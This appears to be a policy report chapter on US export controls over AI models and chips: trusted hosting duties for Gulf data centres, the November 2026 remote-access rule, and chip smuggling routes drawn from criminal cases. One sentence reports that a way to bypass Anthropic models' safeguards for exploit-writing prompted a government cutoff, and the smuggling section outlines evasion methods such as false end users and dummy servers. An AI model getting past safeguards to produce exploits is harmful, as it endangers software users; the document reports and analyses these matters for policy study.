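A host that controls the building, the operator and even the chips can still lose access to the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. This included people in allied countries and foreigners working legally in the United States, some of them Anthropic's own employees.

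The trigger was reportedly the discovery of a way to bypass the models' safeguards and get unrestricted help with finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June a further letter exempted some trusted partners and the company's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned with tighter safeguards on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter.

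Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski believe it was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to a running model, rather than a shipment of chips or a transfer of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). American officials had generally not treated foreign use of software on American servers as an export. The letter came with no published criteria and, at first, no exceptions for allies. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

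The Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, if their developers kept the weights secret. But it would have let American companies store such weights in secure data centres in most countries without a separate licence. The Trump administration dropped the rule as too burdensome, then used its general powers to act more abruptly.

The episode is weak evidence that Washington will use models to coerce its allies. Officials seem to have worried about a security flaw, the interruption was short, and it hurt American customers too, which should make any government hesitate before doing it again. But the episode is strong evidence of how quickly an order to cut off a model can do harm. A ban on chips would have taken months to hurt a European company, while this order stopped some customers in the middle of a task, regardless of where the data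 centre was.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models with GPS. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. A navigation satellite works for many years after launch, but a country that trained its own leading model would have to pay for a better one almost every year. Most hosts can therefore afford only the cheaper hedge of downloading open-weight models.

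## What a trusted host has to promise and prove

American officials cannot guard a building in Abu Dhabi, and they would struggle to get chips back from one, so they ask the operator for promises before the chips leave. In this exchange, called trusted hosting, a host receives chips in return for security, reporting and customer-screening duties that the supplier's government can check. The duties have to deal with four risks:

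- Someone removes chips and sells them to a buyer in a restricted country.
- The chips stay where they are, but the operator rents them to a customer who may not use them.
- Someone copies the weights of a leading model that runs on them.
- The host government seizes the chips, or presses the operator to let it or a third country use them.

The fullest public list of such duties comes from the Data Center Validated End User programme, which BIS set up in October 2024 so that approved data centres could receive chips without a licence for each order. In its Federal Register notice (2024), BIS predicted ten applications. It rewrote the conditions in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule and scrapped both the programme and the rule in November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS does not appear to have named any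 data centre it approved.

### The duties of a validated end user

Under the 2024 rule, an operator could qualify only after its government had assured the US Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be safe. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then examined the application, which described the site's security, staff, suppliers and customers. The operator also had to agree to visits by American officials.

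Physical security makes it harder to carry chips out. Under the January 2025 conditions from BIS, server rooms had to be windowless, and a site needed either round-the-clock patrols or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response. Chips had to travel under a tracked chain of custody, and the operator had to report any theft or loss within 30 days. An outside assessor had to certify every year that the site met a standard based on FedRAMP High, which US agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. The conditions also called for procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but such procedures can't keep the host country's police out for long.

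Inventories can reveal a theft that the guards missed. Twice a year the operator had to tell BIS how many chips of each type it had bought, moved and installed at each site, and how many it had lost, scrapped or resold. Reporting chips as scrapped is an obvious way to hide diversion. Meta's Llama 3 training run implies that up to 9 per cent of chips fail each year, so a site with 100,000 H100s could report 9,000 broken ones annually without raising suspicion, even if some of them still worked. BIS therefore required disposal procedures that it could verify. But with reports only every six months, BIS might not learn about a missing chip until six months after it disappeared.

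The outside assessor certified the site's security but did not have to count chips or check customers. For chip counts and customer checks, BIS relied on the operator's reports and its own right to inspect records and buildings.

Customer screening deals with the misuse of chips that stay in the data centre. The 2024 rule provided for a list of customers every six months, with a description of how each one used the chips. The 2025 conditions barred the armed forces and intelligence services of restricted countries from using the chips, and barred any use for censorship or unlawful surveillance. Operators also needed permission to train the most advanced closed models for companies based outside the United States and its close allies. But the conditions let operators rent out chips for running finished models, because American data centres were free to do the same, so an ordinary Chinese company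 could apparently have remained a customer.

Staffing limits protect against insiders. BIS looked at employment history more than nationality. Nobody who had worked for a restricted country's government or armed forces, or for a company on the Entity List, could enter without an escort. People who had worked for other companies from those countries needed extra vetting. The escort rule would have applied to former Huawei employees, which is awkward in the Gulf, where Huawei has built much of the phone network. An inspector can compare the staff list with the vetting files, but both the operator and the inspector may miss a forged work history.

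Operators also had to stop depending on AI chips and advanced networking equipment from restricted countries, and on telecoms equipment that American regulators consider a security threat. A compromised network switch could give an outsider a way in. This requirement is easier to check than most, because inspectors can examine the equipment and purchase records. It also helps American suppliers, since a host that wanted Nvidia's chips could not also rely on Huawei's.

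Network isolation protects the models. The weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit how much data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers. For a model whose weights fill a terabyte, the dividing line would be:

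1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second

A person reading a chatbot's answers receives perhaps 200 bytes a second, so about 300 simultaneous users would reach the threshold. Almost every commercial service would therefore have needed the narrow interface.

BIS allowed the weights of the most advanced closed models to be kept in a country such as the UAE only if a company from the United States or a close ally owned or operated the facility. An American operator was therefore the main safeguard against theft by the host. The November 2026 rule removed the export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight. Protecting the weights is now mostly up to the developers, except when Washington issues a special order, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

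An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approved status in one country or worldwide, and with it the supply of new chips.

### What the Gulf operators have promised

Outsiders know about the conditions on Gulf licences only through companies, officials and reporters. Axios reported in December 2024 that Microsoft's licence for a data centre in the UAE required it to keep out people from countries under an American arms embargo and anyone working for an organisation based in China. According to Reuters, Microsoft's contract with G42 obliges G42 to check who its customers are and to stop Chinese companies from training models with Microsoft's technology, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. When the Commerce Department authorised chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, it said both companies would have to meet rigorous security and reporting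 requirements but did not publish them.

G42 has published more, but mostly about what it intends to do. The National (2026) reported that G42 released details of its Assurance Compute Framework on 23 February 2026. G42 wants to show regulators continuously where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The chips are to run inside its "Regulated Technology Environment", which combines access controls, staff screening, activity logs and barriers between users. G42's licence announcement, published by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, says this environment is approved under Commerce Department guidelines.

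Continuous data would improve on counting chips twice a year. But G42 announced only its "intent to develop" the framework, and BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* describes the visibility as planned. The announcement names no outside auditor, gives no starting date and sets no penalty for a breach.

G42 also plans "token-level" cryptographic tracking of how its clusters are used. It does not define "token", which could mean a piece of text that a model processes or a digital credential attached to a job. Either way, a cryptographic signature can show that nobody has altered a record, but not that the record is complete. A host could run a secret job on chips that its software never logged. Tamper-resistant meters on the chips would be harder to evade, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research that found no working prototypes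 and estimates that development would take 18 months to four years.

Ordinary billing records already show which customer used how many chips and for how long, and an operator has a commercial reason to keep them accurate. Ansari also describes software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That test used cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tried the software on users who disguise their work.

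The published duties have become lighter as Washington has come to trust the UAE more. Since July 2026, G42 and its cloud company Core42 have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence. The same applies to UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, and to eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), sets no inventory, site-security or inspection duties for these chips, although BIS's general restrictions on end uses and end users still apply. Private agreements may well contain such duties. By contrast, American companies that want to avoid the new licence requirement in Malaysia must report monthly, according to Katten.

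The standard for approval has changed too. The Commerce Secretary now has 30 days to decide on a new applicant, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments no longer have a formal role. The 2025 conditions also required a validated end user to have no ties to military organisations. Read literally, that requirement would have been a problem for G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

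### One campus, two operators

Suppose a campus in Abu Dhabi has chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s. An American cloud company runs 80,000 of them and Core42 runs 20,000, roughly the split that Reuters reported for the Gulf agreement. A G42 subsidiary owns the buildings. The real contracts are private, so the table shows what the published rules and normal cloud practice imply.

| | American company's part | Core42's part |
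|---|---|---|
| Outer gates and power supply | G42's subsidiary | G42's subsidiary |
| Server rooms and administrators' passwords | American company | Core42 |
| Encryption keys | American company or its customers, possibly abroad | Core42 or its customers |
| Full customer list | American company | Core42 |
| Main penalties for a breach | Fines and prosecution in the United States, loss of approval | Loss of approval and of new chips |

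Under the July rule, both operators can import chips without a licence. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* explains that the buyer can be a lender or distributor that BIS has never approved, as long as the final recipient and all end users are approved. The American company could also transfer a row of servers to Core42 without asking BIS. Under the Validated End User programme, it would have needed permission, because an operator could move chips only between its own approved sites.

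Suppose Core42 discovers that a customer renting 1,000 H100s belongs to a Chinese group. That is above the November rule's threshold of about 758 H100-equivalents, so Core42 has to reduce the customer's share or get permission from BIS. Core42's chip suppliers do not normally know who its customers are, but they now have to obtain records of its customer checks. If Core42 does not agree to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the suppliers know of a prohibited use, and they cannot safely ship anything more without a licence.

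If Core42 hides who a customer is and BIS finds out, BIS can fine it, withdraw its approval and cut off new chips, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi will keep running. An American company that did the same would risk fines and criminal charges at home, where most of its managers and assets are. If the UAE government demanded a customer's data, the American company could refuse and delete the encryption keys, while Core42's managers, who live under UAE law, would have little choice but to comply.

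### What a promise is worth

Sceptics say a host's promise can be trusted only to the extent that the host would suffer for breaking it. To enforce its promise, the UAE government would have to act against G42, whose chairman is one of the country's most powerful officials. G42's past also worries some members of Congress. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's ties to Chinese companies. G42 denied having any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry.

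Supporters of trusted hosting can reply that the UAE has little reason to risk the 100,000 or more H100-equivalents it expects every year for the profit on a few thousand. This seems right to me about the country's interests, but an employee who sells a few servers keeps the profit while the country bears the loss. Inventories and staff checks are therefore necessary even if the host government is sincere. The threat to cut off supply also has to be credible. Cutting off G42 would hurt the American companies that share its campus, so Washington might hesitate to do it over a small breach.

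Another objection is that operators usually know when inspectors are coming. The Validated End User programme gave American officials a right to visit but did not require surprise visits. In a 2026 indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege that smugglers fooled inspectors with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers. Inspectors can catch dummies by checking that the machines work. To hide the loss of 10,000 H100s, a host would then have to find 1,250 working eight-chip servers before the visit. Advance warning matters much more when inspectors are looking for barred customers, because an operator can suspend their access for a day and leave nothing to see. To catch that, BIS would need usage and billing records covering the months before the visit.

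No independent audit of a Gulf operator's compliance appears to be public. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE but does not seem to have published any inspection results, and there is no official system yet for accrediting outside auditors of chip exports. Nanos, Nishball and Patel said they could not get access to a Core42 cluster for *ClusterMAX 2.0*, their review of companies that rent out AI chips. The review measures service quality, so a good result would not have shown compliance with export rules. The lack of reported breaches is weak evidence in the operators' favour, because few people outside the companies and the two governments could have noticed one. G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free status on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews it, and BIS could ask for a published audit before renewing it.

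## Renting chips abroad instead of buying them

Chinese companies that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can use them remotely, in data centres that someone else owns in Malaysia, Japan or Australia. The chips never enter China, so for years American export controls hardly affected this practice. ChinaTalk estimates that it gives Chinese companies more computing power than legal purchases, smuggling or Chinese factories. BIS first set a clear limit on it in November 2026.

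### What the tenant gets and what the landlord keeps

A Chinese company can train a model just as well on a rented cluster abroad as on one it owns. Engineers in Beijing log in, upload code and data, run the job for weeks and copy the finished weights home. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models this way in South-East Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The model can then run on Huawei's chips in China.

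Chinese companies can also rent newer chips than they can buy. The H200 is the most advanced chip that the United States licenses for sale to China, but Chinese companies have rented Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300. The extra cost of renting seems bearable. Datasection, a Japanese company, bought servers with 5,000 B200s for $272 million and signed a $406 million contract with the customer who would use them. Over three years the customer pays about 1.5 times the price of the servers, and the rent also covers the building, electricity and staff.

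The company renting out the chips knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It usually can't see what the customer is computing, although steady power use and heavy traffic between servers suggest a training run. The company can also end the contract. Datasection, a Japanese company that is to supply computing power to China's Tencent, may do so if the United States changes its rules on China, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*.

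A customer who loses access to rented chips can't start its next training run on them, but the chips' owner can't take back a model the customer has already copied. Renting is therefore almost as good as owning while relations are calm, but much worse in a dispute. For the US government, a rented chip in Osaka is easier to cut off than one it has let Nvidia sell to Shanghai, because the buyer can keep using that chip until it breaks.

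### How much Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk's median estimate of China's remote access to chips is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a rough upper limit. It starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services, which leaves 16 million. Excluding the chips set aside for leading American developers leaves about 9 million for anyone to rent. ChinaTalk's median would be a plausible 11 per cent of those. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* attributes to Chinese companies 30 per cent of the largest cloud companies' demand in East and South-East Asia outside mainland China, but that figure covers data centres of all kinds.

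Only a few contracts are public, mostly through press reports:

| Tenant and landlord | Location | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and Datasection | Osaka and Sydney | 15,000 Blackwell chips, mostly for Tencent | 34,000 to 51,000 | Osaka site in use by December 2025 |
| ByteDance and Aolani | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 82,000 | Mostly still planned when reported |
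| Tencent and Oracle | South-East Asia | About 100,000, model not disclosed | 100,000 if H100s or H200s, 227,000 if B200s | Cancelled |

The first two contracts add up to at most 133,000 H100-equivalents, or 13 per cent of ChinaTalk's median, so most of its estimate does not rest on contracts outsiders can examine. Datasection has not named its customer, but the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, identified it as Tencent. The chips for ByteDance would cost $2.5 billion, but Aolani, the cloud company buying them, said it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*.

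The Oracle lease, worth about $7 billion over five years with 30 per cent paid in advance, would have been Tencent's largest abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* calculates a price of about $1.60 per chip per hour, well below the $2.80 that SemiAnalysis had recorded for an H100 on a one-year contract. A price this low suggests the lease was for H100s or H200s rather than Blackwell chips.

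On 4 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease after US officials raised concerns. Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report, and neither company commented. The lease was legal at the time, according to 24 Chasa's *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма*, so if the report is right, Washington ended it by raising concerns with Oracle, without needing a rule against it. It is harder to say how much the Chinese officials' visit mattered.

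Chinese companies have rented chips inside the United States too. The Information reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle there, and that the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar deal.

### Why renting was legal

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology. A company that rents out computing time keeps the chips and sends customers only the results of their calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its regulations did not cover computing capacity, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as widely cited guidance for cloud computing in general.

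The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not expressly include chips for a data centre in another country that would rent them to such an entity, which left some doubt about whether they needed a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

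When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also issued a warning to companies that rent out chips. Training a model for a Chinese company was a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company that did such training could be put on the Entity List if the model could support those uses, but ordinary commercial training remained legal.

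Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. He argued that "physical export controls" did not cover such access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, and BIS supported it, but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule. The bill will have to be reintroduced if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

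### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. The bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes the outside authorship as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

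A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre gives companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could approve some.

Like the 2023 rule, the new rule treats a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore as a Chinese customer. It also covers computing done "for" such a company. According to Holland & Knight, this includes work by a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A broad reading could cover a European developer that rents a large cluster and sells access to its model in China.

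**How BIS adds up the computing power.** The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers" that work as a single pool, even if they are linked only digitally. Law firms disagree about which customers' use BIS adds together. Katten describes a separate limit for each customer group, while WilmerHale's summary suggests that BIS adds up the use of all customers from restricted countries. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in one building, the landlord is over the limit on WilmerHale's reading but far below it on Katten's.

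A seller counts as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. The data centre's records of its customer checks must show who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. As in the Core42 example, if a data centre fails to answer the seller's questions, that counts against the seller unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The records can still be false, and a seller in California is unlikely to spot a hidden owner in Hong Kong.

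If a change of customers takes an existing data centre over the limit, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs permission even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. According to Legal 500, the rule is unclear about what happens to an operator that applies in time but has had no answer by then.

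**The exemption for recommender systems.** A supplier needs no licence if the chips are used only to rank, filter or suggest products or content, as in a TikTok feed, and it reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images or software. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so someone has to check how customers use them. Katten also found that the text contradicts itself, because the preamble suggests that suppliers will need a licence after 90 days even for recommender systems.

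BIS also announced that a stricter reading of its 2023 rule had applied all along. Under this reading, chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, whatever the centre's total capacity. BIS told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. A site whose only tenant was Tencent would therefore have needed a licence from the start, though Datasection says the Commerce Department approved its use of the chips. Nvidia seems to have anticipated the test. 24 Chasa, citing the Financial Times, reports that in early November Nvidia told its cloud customers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies.

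#### Licences for six countries, and new duties for foundries

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will use the chips, so a hospital in Kuala Lumpur with no Chinese connections may need a licence for a single server. To be exempt, American companies must file monthly reports that name the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can add more countries to the list, and has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

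The UAE has easier terms. BIS keeps the exception for approved companies and presumes it will approve other applications. The remote access limit still applies in the UAE, and to American companies everywhere abroad.

The foundry provisions deal with cases where a Chinese company designs its own chip and has it made outside China. Foundries now need a licence to supply certain advanced AI chips to a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised, wherever the chips are going. Foundries must check both where the designer is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters (National Law Review, 2026). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by opening a design office in Singapore, and Singaporean designers also face more checks.

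### How much computing 12 million TPP allows

The threshold comes to fewer chips for Nvidia's newer models, because each has a higher TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

| Chip | TPP per chip | Smallest number over the limit | In standard systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of eight chips |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 72 servers of eight chips |
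| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 5 racks of 72 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 4 racks of 72 chips |

Each number in the third column equals about 758 H100-equivalents. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries import more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and the newest leading models have probably needed more. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that:

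757 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

5 × 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 1.7 billion seconds, or about 53 years

The result is the same for 333 B200s. A tenant with 222 B300s would need about 80 years, because the B300 is no faster than a B200 at 16-bit arithmetic and its higher TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic. To finish in 100 days, a company would need about 146,000 H100s or 64,000 B200s, nearly 200 times the limit. The chips in the Oracle lease, if they were H100s, could have finished in about five months.

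The limit is a serious obstacle to Chinese companies training the largest models abroad, but they can still have good ones. DeepSeek's technical report lists 2.79 million chip-hours for training V3, which 757 H100s could supply in about five months. A company can also use a cluster of this size to adapt an existing model or serve a finished one to many customers.

### Objections to the rule

**BIS may lack the legal authority.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that this covers computing as a service, and points out that BIS had supported a bill to expand its authority. BIS responds that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. This is fairly convincing for new shipments, because governments have long restricted goods according to what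 the buyer will do with them. It is weaker for chips already in place, because BIS calls a change of customer a "transfer" even though the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner.

BIS's claim about the 2023 rule is the hardest to accept. BIS asked cloud providers that same year how it might regulate remote access, which would be odd if the rule already covered a data centre with one large Chinese tenant.

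No court had ruled on these questions by early December 2026, and no lawsuit appears to have been reported. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the judicial review that government agencies ordinarily face, so a challenger would probably have to show that the bureau had clearly exceeded its powers. A cloud company that needs export licences also has good reason not to sue the bureau that grants them.

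**The rule favours American cloud companies.** In Johor, Microsoft can install chips without a licence while a Malaysian competitor waits for one. Supporters can argue that American companies are easier to punish for breaking the rules. But American companies also lose business, because the remote access limit has no exemption for them. Oracle, for example, is one of ByteDance's main suppliers in the region.

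The National Law Review notes that the rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have never been exported. A Chinese company could respond by renting chips in Texas. American officials can investigate a data centre operator there more easily than one abroad, but if the aim is to limit how much computing power Chinese developers have, it makes no difference where the chips are.

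Huawei could not soon replace the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The companies would certainly try to switch to Huawei if they lost their foreign clusters, and officials in Guangdong were already pressing Tencent to do so. But ChinaTalk's median estimate of what they rent is 1.03 million H100-equivalents, more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026, and Huawei already has customers for those. The objection that they would switch to Huawei will be stronger if Chinese memory production grows as planned, because Huawei could then supply companies that rent out chips in Malaysia as well as buyers in China.

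**Companies can split their rentals among providers.** A company could rent 700 H100s in each of many data centres, and no provider would need to know about the others. This works badly for training one large model, because the company would have to connect the sites, which would probably make them linked data centres under the rule. It works better for serving a finished model, because each copy needs only a few chips and the copies don't have to communicate. Even so, a company would need 133 data centres to get 100,000 H100s while staying below the limit in each. Chinese companies would need more than 1,350 to keep all the capacity ChinaTalk estimates they rent. Splitting could preserve a useful part of that capacity, mostly for running models and small experiments.

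### Congress and Beijing respond

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rule. He said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the Commerce Department had done too little to keep advanced chips from China, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Senators were also considering proposals on licence reviews, chip tracking and aligning allied controls.

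Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, thought the controversy over Jensen Huang drove the decision, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive four days before the announcement, amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. The controversy may explain the timing, but the House had voted to restrict remote access ten months earlier.

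China's Commerce Ministry joined the Foreign Ministry in condemning the rule and said it departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The rule's effect will depend on which licences BIS grants. BIS could refuse them all, or approve large clusters on condition that the companies renting out the chips report what their Chinese customers do. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and has not published the criteria it will use.

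## How chips are smuggled, and how many

Chinese buyers who can't rent chips abroad, or don't want to depend on a foreign provider, can buy smuggled ones. The first large criminal cases show fairly clearly how smugglers work, but they are much less useful for estimating how many chips are smuggled into China.

### The usual route

Most of the alleged schemes have the same steps:

1. A company in the United States or Asia orders servers and names an end user in a country where the supplier can legally send them.
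2. The supplier ships the servers to Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan.
3. A freight forwarder there sends them on to Hong Kong or mainland China, often in new boxes and with a false description.
4. A Chinese customer who ordered in advance takes delivery, or a reseller puts them on the market.

False end users matter most. Until November 2026, an American company needed no licence to ship H100 servers to Malaysia or Singapore, so the first shipment looked like ordinary trade.

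Federal prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer, smuggled AI hardware to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* describes an order in the indictment for 27 H100 servers, at about $7.6 million in total. At eight chips per server, that would be 216 H100s. The packing list for the shipment from the Los Angeles area gave its destination as Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to prosecutors, one of Lui's partners emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone to China.

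Alan Hao Hsu of Texas has admitted to a similar scheme. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, his company, Hao Global, had been inactive for ten years when he began buying H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina in October 2024. He travelled there on 12 November to inspect the chips. They left for Singapore on 25 November as "Computer Servers" and continued to Hong Kong.

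Smaller consignments take other routes. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation funded mostly by the US government, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy perhaps 450 H100s. Some of the chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where chip-testing plants provide a plausible reason for the shipments (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls.

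C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. At about $30,000 each, they were probably equivalent to 56 H100s or slightly more. The buyers had hidden them inside much larger contracts with small local suppliers.

### Who profits and who knows

Brokers and resellers have the best chance of large profits. In July 2025 the Financial Times found Chinese distributors selling ready-built racks of Nvidia's B200s for about $500,000, 50% more than in the United States, according to Finansavisen's *Smugles for milliarder* (2025). For a rack of eight B200s (18 H100-equivalents), the difference is roughly $170,000, which is shared by everyone between the American supplier and the Chinese customer.

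Some margins have been larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists a 2024 deal in which servers with about 2,000 H100-equivalents sold for $103 million, compared with about $50 million at the manufacturer's price. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers probably made $140 million on three reported deals.

Smuggling profits depend on scarcity. Finansavisen reports that demand for smuggled chips fell somewhat when Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025. A year later the Financial Times found that black-market prices had doubled in a few months, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

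Only the broker has to know the whole route. The supplier sees an order and a declared end user, but usually nothing after the first delivery. The forwarder has both addresses but may have only a false description of the goods. Some of Hsu's chips were described in his papers as "adapter modules", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The Chinese customer can guess that the chips were smuggled, but selling them inside China is legal, according to Epoch AI.

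Payments are harder to disguise. Prosecutors say Hsu's company had almost no money of its own and received more than $50 million from companies and individuals with links to China. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia, which would normally charge for moving servers and had no obvious reason to pay for them.

### The criminal cases

The table covers the main cases made public by early December 2026. The H100-equivalents for the Super Micro, Singapore and ALX cases come from Epoch AI, as does the number that Hsu delivered. The other figures are conversions from the number of chips or a typical price.

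| Case | Value and chips | H100-equivalents | Method | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | $390 million of servers | 15,600 | False statements to suppliers about the end user | Three people charged with fraud |
| ALX Solutions, California, 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | 1,600 | Exports without a licence | Two people charged |
| Hsu and Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper), December 2025 | $160.8 million of H100s and H200s ordered, about $50 million delivered | 5,700 ordered, 1,776 delivered | Shell company, false shipping papers, transit through Singapore and Malaysia | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
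| Gong and Yuan (Operation Gatekeeper), December 2025 | More than $30 million of Nvidia chips | About 1,000 | Labels of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN"; inspectors told to conceal the destination | Both charged |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold, at least $510 million of them diverted in spring 2025 | 141,000 sold, 29,000 diverted | Buyer in South-East Asia, unmarked boxes, dummy servers | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
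| Taiwan, 2026 | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which reached China | 3,500, of which 2,000 reached China | Shell companies, forged papers, Japan as the declared destination | Nine people indicted |
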